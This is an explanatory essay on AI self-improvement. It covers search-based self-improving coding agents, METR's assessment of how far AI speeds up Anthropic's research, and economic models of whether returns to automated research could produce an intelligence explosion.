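A program that generates many variants and keeps the best will usually make progress even if it never gets better at generating them. Several researchers describe work on self-improving programs mainly as search. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) says the whole line of research aims to explore possible coding-agent designs efficiently. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) notes that most progress so far has been in how systems store agents and choose which one to edit or test next. The clade estimate is an improvement of this kind,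 but people designed it, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine can't rewrite its own rule for choosing ancestors.

The versions with a frozen editor show roughly how much search contributes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, search with the original editor produced 63 percent of the full gain on SWE-bench and 58 percent on Polyglot. For the hyperagents, it produced about half of the gain on robot rewards and none on paper review. A better editor seems to matter most when the original is badly suited to the task.

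These shares don't show whether the gain was worth the computing. The best agent in the SWE-bench run made several attempts at each problem and picked one, so it used more computing per problem than its ancestor, which might also have done better with several attempts. *Dalek* cites a 2026 study that compared automatically rewriting the scaffold with letting the model try more often or work longer, giving both approaches the same feedback and the same amount of computing. (This is a different paper from *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, whose lead author is also called Wang.) Rewriting did not consistently do better, and the rewritten scaffolds helped only to a limited extent on new tasks.

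The cleanest way to test whether a program has become better at making improvements is to have its old and new versions improve the same thing. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) calls this the ignition test. The researchers compared an agent produced by 50 steps of self-improvement with the human-written agent that had driven those steps. They gave each agent 50 more steps to improve the same research agent and ran the comparison three times.

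The self-improved agent's runs took about 20 steps on average to reach their final range of scores, while the human-written agent's took about 40. If that difference were real, the program would have roughly halved the number of steps its successor needed. But each agent had only three runs, so the paper calls the result inconclusive and claims only that the self-improved agent was not obviously worse at driving improvement than the human-written one.

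## How much does AI now speed up AI research?

Walsh's speech recogniser could not improve itself because transcribing speech is not part of AI research. Current language models contribute to that research by writing training code, running experiments and analysing the results. If models get better at AI research, that skill overlaps with the capacity to improve. This holds at least for a laboratory treated as a single system, because a better model can help build the next one.

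The overlap is relevant to Walsh's expectation that capable systems would not speed up their own improvement, though it doesn't refute his logical claim, since most skills still have nothing to do with AI research. Finding out whether current systems do speed up their own improvement, and by how much, requires evidence about work inside a few companies, and until recently almost all of it came from the companies themselves.

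### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt at an answer. METR's staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in training, records of how much more efficient the company's algorithms had become, and staff surveys. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes much of the assessment, they also held about 15 interviews.

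METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The team members disagreed with one another and had not expected this result. METR explains that a marked acceleration would normally be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing amounts of compute, so some other input would have to grow very fast to compensate.

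METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though it considers the number very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The two estimates are easy to misread as saying that AI has doubled the speed of research. If the earlier pace is 1 and the present pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the difference, then

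pace without the added use of AI = 1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2

speed-up from the added use of AI = 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

The same calculation gives a speed-up of about 1.2 if the true pace is 1.3, and about 2.1 if it is 3. These figures are relative to Anthropic's own research in 2024 and 2025, when its researchers already had some help from AI, so the speed-up over having no AI would be somewhat larger.

Anthropic was more cautious in its own August 2026 risk report. It said that AI had made research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, as Benzinga (2026) reported. METR compared this report with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research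 group says*. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since the pace of research can double even if AI speeds it up by a factor of less than two.

### One number from many benchmarks

METR's main public evidence is a measure called the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original to compare models that had taken different tests. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and assumes that

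expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A program then looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.2 (invented figures). A model with a capability of 140 should score about 12 percent, one at 150 should score 50 percent, and one at 160 about 88 percent.

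This avoids a problem with single benchmarks, which stop being informative as scores approach the maximum. In the example, a model at 170 scores about 98 percent and a model at 180 about 99.8. The second is ten points more capable, but a few wrong labels in the test would hide the difference. An index can rely on harder benchmarks for such models, but these are becoming scarce. Anthropic lowered its confidence in its August estimate because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure in publicly available models.

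Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Walsh's warning about scales applies to this comparison. The formula determines what counts as an equal step in capability, so one that stretched or compressed the top of the scale would give a different ratio. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't include this uncertainty, because it was calculated with the scale fixed.

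### A faster trend or a single jump?

A lasting acceleration is hard to tell from a one-off jump when the record is short. If a company's scores normally rise 15 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 14, they rise 29 points that year. A line fitted to that year's scores will show that progress has nearly doubled, even though the gain may return to 15 points the following year.

Anthropic's analysis in April 2026, after it had built Claude Mythos Preview, gave very different results depending on where the faster trend was assumed to begin. If it began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of about 1.9. If it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The second estimate rested almost entirely on the gap between two models released two months apart. In May, Todd considered in *Are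 the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Mythos might be a single data point that owed its score to a one-time jump in training compute.

By October, METR had better evidence from three more Anthropic models, all unreleased, which the assessment calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Their training runs ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The system card for another Anthropic model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single step at Mythos, but that the internal models make this hard to maintain.

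The assessment also partly answers the point about compute. Training compute kept growing, and it presumably still accounts for much of the underlying progress, but METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from compute growing faster than before.

According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that others found the larger speed-up surprising.

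### Where the estimate could be wrong

METR gives three reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. The index also covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, which are the easiest tasks for developers to train a model on. Chan and Huamani report METR's warning, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have sped up as much. Much of AI research is messy in this sense, so a doubling on the index could mean a smaller gain in research ability.

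The last reason is that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. If the normal rate was a fifth higher than the measured one, for example, the factor of 1.9 would drop to about 1.6.

The error may also be in the other direction. Some growth rates appeared to rise further in the most recent data, and automating more research tasks could speed progress up again. METR also saw signs that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

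The public can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's staff concede that this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that readers must trust METR's judgment far more than is ideal. Outsiders have a benchmark trend, which supports the claim that progress sped up, and a summary of METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause. The claim that AI was the main cause is therefore much less certain than the claim that progress sped up.

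There is some reason to trust METR, which is funded by donations and doesn't take payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up research. He acknowledged that the redactions make the findings harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement, in which he also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

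The size of the speed-up matters in practice because Anthropic has committed itself to thresholds for it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but credits the investigation to her colleagues, read the results as showing that Anthropic had passed the point its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

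### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than those measured by benchmarks. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

METR considers these polls very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. Writing code faster, for example, doesn't reduce the computing time that training runs and large experiments need. By Amdahl's law, if 55 percent of the work that goes into a new model became 12 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the model would be finished only about twice as fast. So the polls could be accurate about the tasks people had in mind and still fit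 METR's overall estimate.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects, and allowed AI tools on a random selection of the tasks. Afterwards the programmers believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about their effect in 2026, but there is no obvious reason to think people have become better at estimating that effect.

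Surveys have their own problems. An Anthropic system card reported that heavy users of the company's models estimated their gain at a median of 2 times and a mean above 3. A mean so far above the median implies that a few people gave very high answers, and heavy users are probably the people the models help most. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on the user wunan's page didn't believe the numbers and cited the METR trial.

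Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also cited a staff survey, but as evidence that its models were not close to automating research. The survey covered 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) found that the results provided little evidence either way because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the wording could have influenced the answers. The summary of the results had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence, including its own tests. It also objected that the argument had considered only full automation, when AI might speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it.

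### Eight times as much code

The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research is in programming, because a company can count the code. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged 8 times as much code per day into its software as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since counting lines measures quantity rather than quality. The company says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, so they have no direct incentive to pad the total.

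Thomas Kwa of METR used several standard economic models to estimate how much more research eight times as much code produces (Kwa, 2026). If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, all of the models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of a researcher at Anthropic.

One common economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, illustrates this kind of reasoning. Suppose that

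research output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

where s is the importance of code, and the amount of other work stays the same. Eight times as much code then multiplies the output by 8^s. If s is a third, output doubles, and if s is a half, it rises by a factor of 2.8. The result depends heavily on the assumption about quality. If agents write two lines where a person used to write one, the real increase in code is fourfold, and with s at a third output rises by a factor of only 1.6.

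Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. His estimate also concerns one researcher's output. If every researcher at a laboratory produced twice as much, the laboratory would still have to run twice as many experiments on the same computers, so its models might not improve twice as fast.

### The work that Claude "leads"

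In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure intended to cover more than coding. It rates how far Claude has automated each part of the company's AI research and development. The share of work that reached the fourth level of the scale, where Claude leads under human supervision, rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

Anthropic discloses that its own models made the ratings. If those models give Claude too much credit, the true share is lower than 26 percent. A constant bias is unlikely to explain the whole rise from less than 1 percent, but changes in how the models rate or how staff describe their work could have contributed.

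Even if the 26 percent of the work that Claude leads took no time, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast if the rest took as long as before. Claude may also speed up the other 74 percent by assisting the people in charge of it, and METR's interviews suggest that most of the gain comes from such assistance. But the first quarter of the work to be automated is probably the easiest, and may matter less to progress than its size suggests. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the curve and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. His projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over, which six months of data can't establish.

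### Running experiments

Agents have also become good at setting up experiments, finding out why they failed and adjusting them until they work. Researchers spend much of their time on this once somebody has decided what to test.

In its GPT-6.2 system card of 17 November 2026, OpenAI treats the model as the first it has released at the "High" level for AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is at this level if its effect is like giving every researcher at the company a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, "Critical", covers fully automated AI research. The tests behind the finding include working out what has gone wrong in research and the NanoGPT speedrun.

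Both tests have a clear measure of success, since somebody can confirm a bug's cause and a training run either reaches the target sooner or doesn't. They therefore suit a level that OpenAI defines by comparison with an engineer, but they are less informative about whether a model can choose a problem worth working on. Agents could invent a new training method for the speedrun, but they can also lower the time by combining known tricks, which is mostly what Prime Intellect's agents did.

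Before Claude Mythos Preview was released, METR tried to test a little more than its engineering by giving it a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution, so the model could not have read the answer in its training data. Mythos rediscovered four of the five key insights, whereas Opus 4.6 had found two. An experienced research engineer would have needed several days to a week to come up with the same ideas, implement them and test them, according to *METR*, hugobowne's summary of the evaluation. But the model judged the quality of its ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. These weaknesses matter more when a laboratory is deciding which idea deserves a month of its computers than in a problem with five known insights, where a model can pursue some bad ideas without much harm.

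### Finding something new

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on a harder task. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 investigated the research questions of two papers that had not yet been published, working from start to finish. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers assessed the two results and rejected both. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had a similar outcome.

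Two cases are a small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. The models were also older than the unreleased ones Anthropic's staff were using by October. But METR found the same pattern with Mythos, in which the agents could carry out a study but were much weaker at judging whether it had shown anything.

The publicly known part of Anthropic's internal evidence is consistent with this. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up its research mainly as an assistant. According to McCandlish's summary, the assessment found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, but outsiders can't tell how strong those signs were.

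A new learning method found by AI would be the clearest counterexample to Walsh's historical claim, but there is little evidence of one so far. The best cases, such as Disco103, came from searches that people designed for that purpose, and AlphaEvolve only made existing training code faster. Neither METR nor Anthropic has publicly described a case in which a language model looked for a better learning algorithm on its own initiative, found one, and had it adopted by a laboratory for its main models.

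Anthropic argues that progress may not depend on AI making large leaps. New designs as important as the transformer, the type of network behind all the large language models discussed here, come years apart, and most of the progress in between is incremental work, the kind Claude now does well. The Decoder quotes the company as saying it is "genuinely unclear" whether current training methods could ever enable a model to make the larger leaps.

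The NanoGPT speedrun gives this argument some support, since its later records came mostly from many small changes. If a laboratory progresses the same way, agents can raise its capacity to improve just by testing small changes quickly, without inventing anything as original as Muon. Anthropic's evidence suggests that people still do most of the hard thinking that Walsh credited with improving deep learning, but that they now find out much sooner whether an idea works.

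## Would each improvement make the next one easier?

Testing ideas sooner speeds up a laboratory now, but runaway growth requires each improvement to speed up the ones after it, even as the remaining improvements get harder to find. Walsh doubted this in another of his six arguments, which concerns diminishing returns. AI research tends to begin with plenty of "low hanging fruit", he wrote, and then becomes very difficult. A system might therefore improve itself infinitely many times and still stay below a fixed ceiling. If its intelligence starts at 1, the first improvement adds ½, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total is

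1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

so the system never gets beyond double its original intelligence.

Yampolskiy replied that shrinking gains can also add up without limit. In the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, every term is smaller than the last, yet the sum eventually passes any number. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 272 million to pass 20. Diminishing returns therefore don't have to lead to a ceiling, but a system that improved at this rate would be too slow to count as an intelligence explosion.

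Neither series accounts for how long each improvement takes. Suppose the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The system would then make infinitely many improvements within two years. Its intelligence would become infinite if the gains were harmonic, but with Walsh's gains it would only reach the ceiling sooner.

Walsh added that the problems themselves may become harder. He cited the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. Lambert wrote on Interconnects that he expects the same brake to offset the progress of current models. Yampolskiy thought a better system might find better improvements, and considered this as possible as diminishing returns.

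### A race between effort and difficulty

Economists model this by comparing how fast research effort grows with how fast further progress gets harder. Software efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on LessWrong, quotes r > 1 as the usual condition for runaway progress in software.

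To see where the condition comes from, suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles too. But each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers share that work, so

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

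The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and that twice as many researchers always do twice as much useful work.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 months | 17 months | 24.6 years |
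| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 1,023 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. Even with r = 2, each doubling takes 41 percent more work than the last, but the workforce grows faster than the work required. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 41 months in the model, so something outside it would have to stop them. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, and efficiency rises by the same amount every year without leveling off. To produce Walsh's halving gains, the model would need a limit on efficiency, just as a language model's loss has a minimum it can't fall below.

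The rows for 0.8 and 1.2 are hard to tell apart at first. Three doublings take 43 months at 0.8 and 32 at 1.2, and a change in funding or a lucky discovery could easily hide the difference. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. Above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. A system can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and it can progress rapidly without passing 1.

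The assumption about researchers working in parallel is generous. If twice as many researchers do only 41 percent more useful work, r = 2 no longer gives an explosion, and every doubling takes 12 months. The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that the real penalty may be much worse. In the experiments he reviews, running more agents solved many problems faster but helped much less with harder problems, and the gains often shrank very quickly. He warns that few such experiments exist.

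### Fish, drugs and computer chips

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion requires extraordinary growth, and that its proponents therefore need strong evidence. In a model by Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Ordinary exponential growth of 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to produce a thousandfold increase.

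Thorstad also warns against assuming that a fast trend will continue. In 1960 one group of researchers fitted a curve to the world's population, which was growing at an increasing rate, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect the population to flatten out at around 11 billion by 2100.

His main reason for doubt is that research is like fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 drugs approved by the US regulator, compared with less than one in the 2000s. Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving only because the industry spent far more on research.

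Research productivity can fall this way even when r is above 1. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, which makes roughly 21 doublings over the whole period. The industry needed about 18 times as much research effort to keep that up while productivity fell 18-fold, and an 18-fold increase is a little over 4 doublings. On these figures, r for chips was about 5. Progress would have accelerated sharply if every doubling in chip capacity had also doubled the number of chip researchers. It didn't accelerate because better chips don't automatically produce more engineers.

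Ideas were getting harder to find in all the older examples, but AI research differs from them mainly because its product could take over the research. Thorstad is still right about the burden of proof, because a high r for chips is weak evidence about r for AI software.

### Estimates of r for AI

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI examined several software fields, including computer vision, reinforcement learning (measured by how much practice it needs), and programs for solving logical formulas and planning problems. Doubling the research effort in these fields generally more than doubled efficiency. But the data covered only ten years for computer vision and four for reinforcement learning, and the three researchers warned of serious problems with all the estimation methods.

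Critics also object that these fields are much narrower than the general ability an AI researcher needs. A program that recognises images with less computation doesn't necessarily choose better experiments. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that the true r is lower, because a narrow problem such as checkers can run out of possible improvements, while a broad one offers more ways to improve.

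In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the speed of progress in AI software with growth in the number of human researchers. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which implies an r above 1.

Counting only people is likely to make r look too high, because researchers have also had more and more computers for their experiments. Suppose software efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles. Dividing the growth rates gives

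r = ln 3 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.6

If half of the research budget is spent on computing that grows 3.3-fold a year, total research effort grows about 2.6-fold, and r drops to about 1.2.

The growth of software efficiency is itself very uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected several estimates. They assume that research effort triples each year, and on that assumption each estimate implies a different r:

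| Estimate of yearly growth in software efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (first stage of training, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (first stage of training, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (first stage of training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold estimate, so their r is exactly 1. Across the full range of estimates, the loop could slow down drastically or run away. Research effort may also have begun to grow much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. If software progress hasn't sped up to match, r is now lower than the table suggests.

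### Would a million researchers have enough computers?

Automated AI researchers need chips both to run on and for their experiments. In 2024, about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training that never reached a product. Automation could increase the number of researchers enormously without adding any computers for them to use.

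Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough computers for 1,000 experiments a month. If each researcher learns only from running an experiment, a million researchers would learn no more than the first 1,000. Economists would call researchers and computers complements in this case. But researchers might replace some computing with thought. They could find a bug before it ruins a run, stop hopeless runs early or design a smaller experiment that answers the same question. The two would then be substitutes, and extra researchers would keep helping.

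In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well computing can substitute for researchers, using the behaviour of AI companies. If researchers become more expensive relative to computing and companies buy much more computing instead, the two are good substitutes. If companies keep the same mix, the two are complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, to which Whitfill and Wu also contributed, calls their findings inconclusive.

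Researchers don't yet know whether experiments have to get bigger as models do. If they can test ideas on models of a fixed ability, each doubling of software efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many experiments, partly relieving the shortage of computing power. But if some ideas can be judged only on models close to full size, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can test only a few of them at a time.

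A related problem is that some algorithms help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of training computing. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to a million does nothing. Research by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that progress has in fact been faster at large scale, though much less sharply than in this formula. Part of the reason may be that researchers expected bigger computers every year and looked for methods to suit them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs.

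Companies can also use the money they earn from better AI to buy more chips, which they can use to improve AI further. This second loop could accelerate progress even if r for software were below 1, but it is slower because somebody has to build the chips, data centres and power supply. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some critics of METR's study attribute Anthropic's progress to spending on computing that is growing even faster. METR's finding that the recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computing is a partial answer.

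### What is a point of capability worth?

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave another reason for doubt in 2018, in a post for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. Computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms had both grown exponentially since the 1980s. But the ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line. He suggested that designing machines might be similar. If the speed of improvement depended only on the logarithm of intelligence, then after time T intelligence would have grown roughly as

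T × log T

which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten found this kind of diminishing return very plausible, though he acknowledged that nobody could know for sure.

The straight line depends on the rating scale, however. On the Elo scale, which chess players use, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A program whose rating rises in a straight line therefore improves its odds against any fixed opponent exponentially. The chart alone can't show whether returns are diminishing in the sense that matters for self-improvement, which depends on how much an extra point speeds up the search for the next one.

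Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this question for AI. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which resembles a chess rating in that it rises by a roughly constant amount whenever training computing is multiplied by a fixed factor. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × (growth in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

Models gain 6.5 points when the computing used to train them grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better software has the same effect as more computing. With r = 1, each point must therefore add at least 15 percent to research productivity. This means that the about 4.5 points gained by doubling software efficiency must roughly double the research effort.

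Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI didn't clearly make programmers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4. Even that is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

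The calculation is rough, and two of its choices could change the answer. The first is the value of r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the average gain of 9 percent per point. The second is averaging the productivity gain over all 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight, each of those would be worth about 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to be worth more, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

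Other evidence suggests that returns still diminish quickly for any one model. METR compared what people and agents achieve for a given amount of money on the NanoGPT speedrun. Human labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham compares this to picking apples, where an agent soon takes the ones it can reach. A better model may find improvements that the current one can't, so the plateau limits what a company can gain from running more copies of the same model but is weaker evidence of what its successor will find.

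### Five to ten times too weak?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on Noah Smith's blog in September 2026, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a much smaller gap, with 15 percent needed and 9 percent observed.

Their formula also gives a gap close to Naam's if AI helps less than Anthropic's staff believe. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is only about 2 to 4 percent per point, which makes the loop 3.5 to 7 times too weak. These workers weren't necessarily doing AI research with the best models, so their answers aren't conclusive. But much of the difference between the estimates could come from disagreement about how useful AI already is.

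Naam relies heavily on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time. They reached 80 percent reliability only on tasks of about 15 minutes, and did no better in July 2026 than in the previous months. Benchmark trends would have predicted that one of OpenAI's models at the time could handle tasks of about 4 hours with the same reliability. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, but a sixteenfold gap is a good reason not to treat benchmark scores as measures of research ability.

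The records are weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because they show how often models work unaided, while METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. A model that needs a correction every 20 minutes can still save its user most of a day. This also helps explain OpenAI's report in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

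Full automation would not guarantee an explosion either, although Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues, like Naam, point out that even fully autonomous AI researchers would face diminishing returns. In the table of doubling times, AI does all the research in every row, but progress still slows down in two of them.

Even if the loop becomes self-sustaining, it might not stay that way. If AI could improve only one of two equally costly steps in training a model, then by Amdahl's law it could at most halve the total cost, and progress would stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as speeding up existing code, and less with designing new architectures, which take many more resources to test. For the same reason, models might become much better at improving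 algorithms without becoming much better at most other work.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith's later summary of the debate, adds two opposing views. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with computer chips, r could still be above 1. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition to producing major results within a few years. He thinks both fields contain many easy gains for anyone persistent enough to collect them. The speedrun supports his view that easy gains exist, but so far the agents have run out of them quickly.

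### Years of progress in months

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, writing in a personal capacity. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their argument. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Those systems would help build better ones, and the workforce would grow again. The researchers think preliminary evidence suggests that this loop could overcome diminishing returns and compress years of progress into months or less.

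According to Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, the September paper describes an explosion as far from certain and lists limited computing, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs as possible obstacles. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that some "tentative extrapolations" in the paper have AI doing months-long research projects by mid-2028. The September paper and the Cunningham paper disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the Cunningham paper estimates whether the loop sustains itself now, while the September paper warns about what the loop could do after AI has taken over the research.

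A large enough workforce could also compress years of progress into months without a self-sustaining loop. With r = 0.5, ten doublings of software efficiency would take 1,023 years. If a company suddenly had 1,000 times as much research effort, and all of it were useful, those doublings would take about one year. Progress would slow throughout that year, but efficiency would still rise about a thousandfold. Showing that r is below 1 therefore doesn't rule out rapid change.

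This example depends on the extra effort being useful. If 1,000 times as many researchers did only about 32 times as much useful work (the square root of 1,000), the ten doublings would take 32 years. A shortage of computers for experiments could have the same effect. The September paper's scenario depends more on how much the millionth AI researcher contributes than on how many a company can run.

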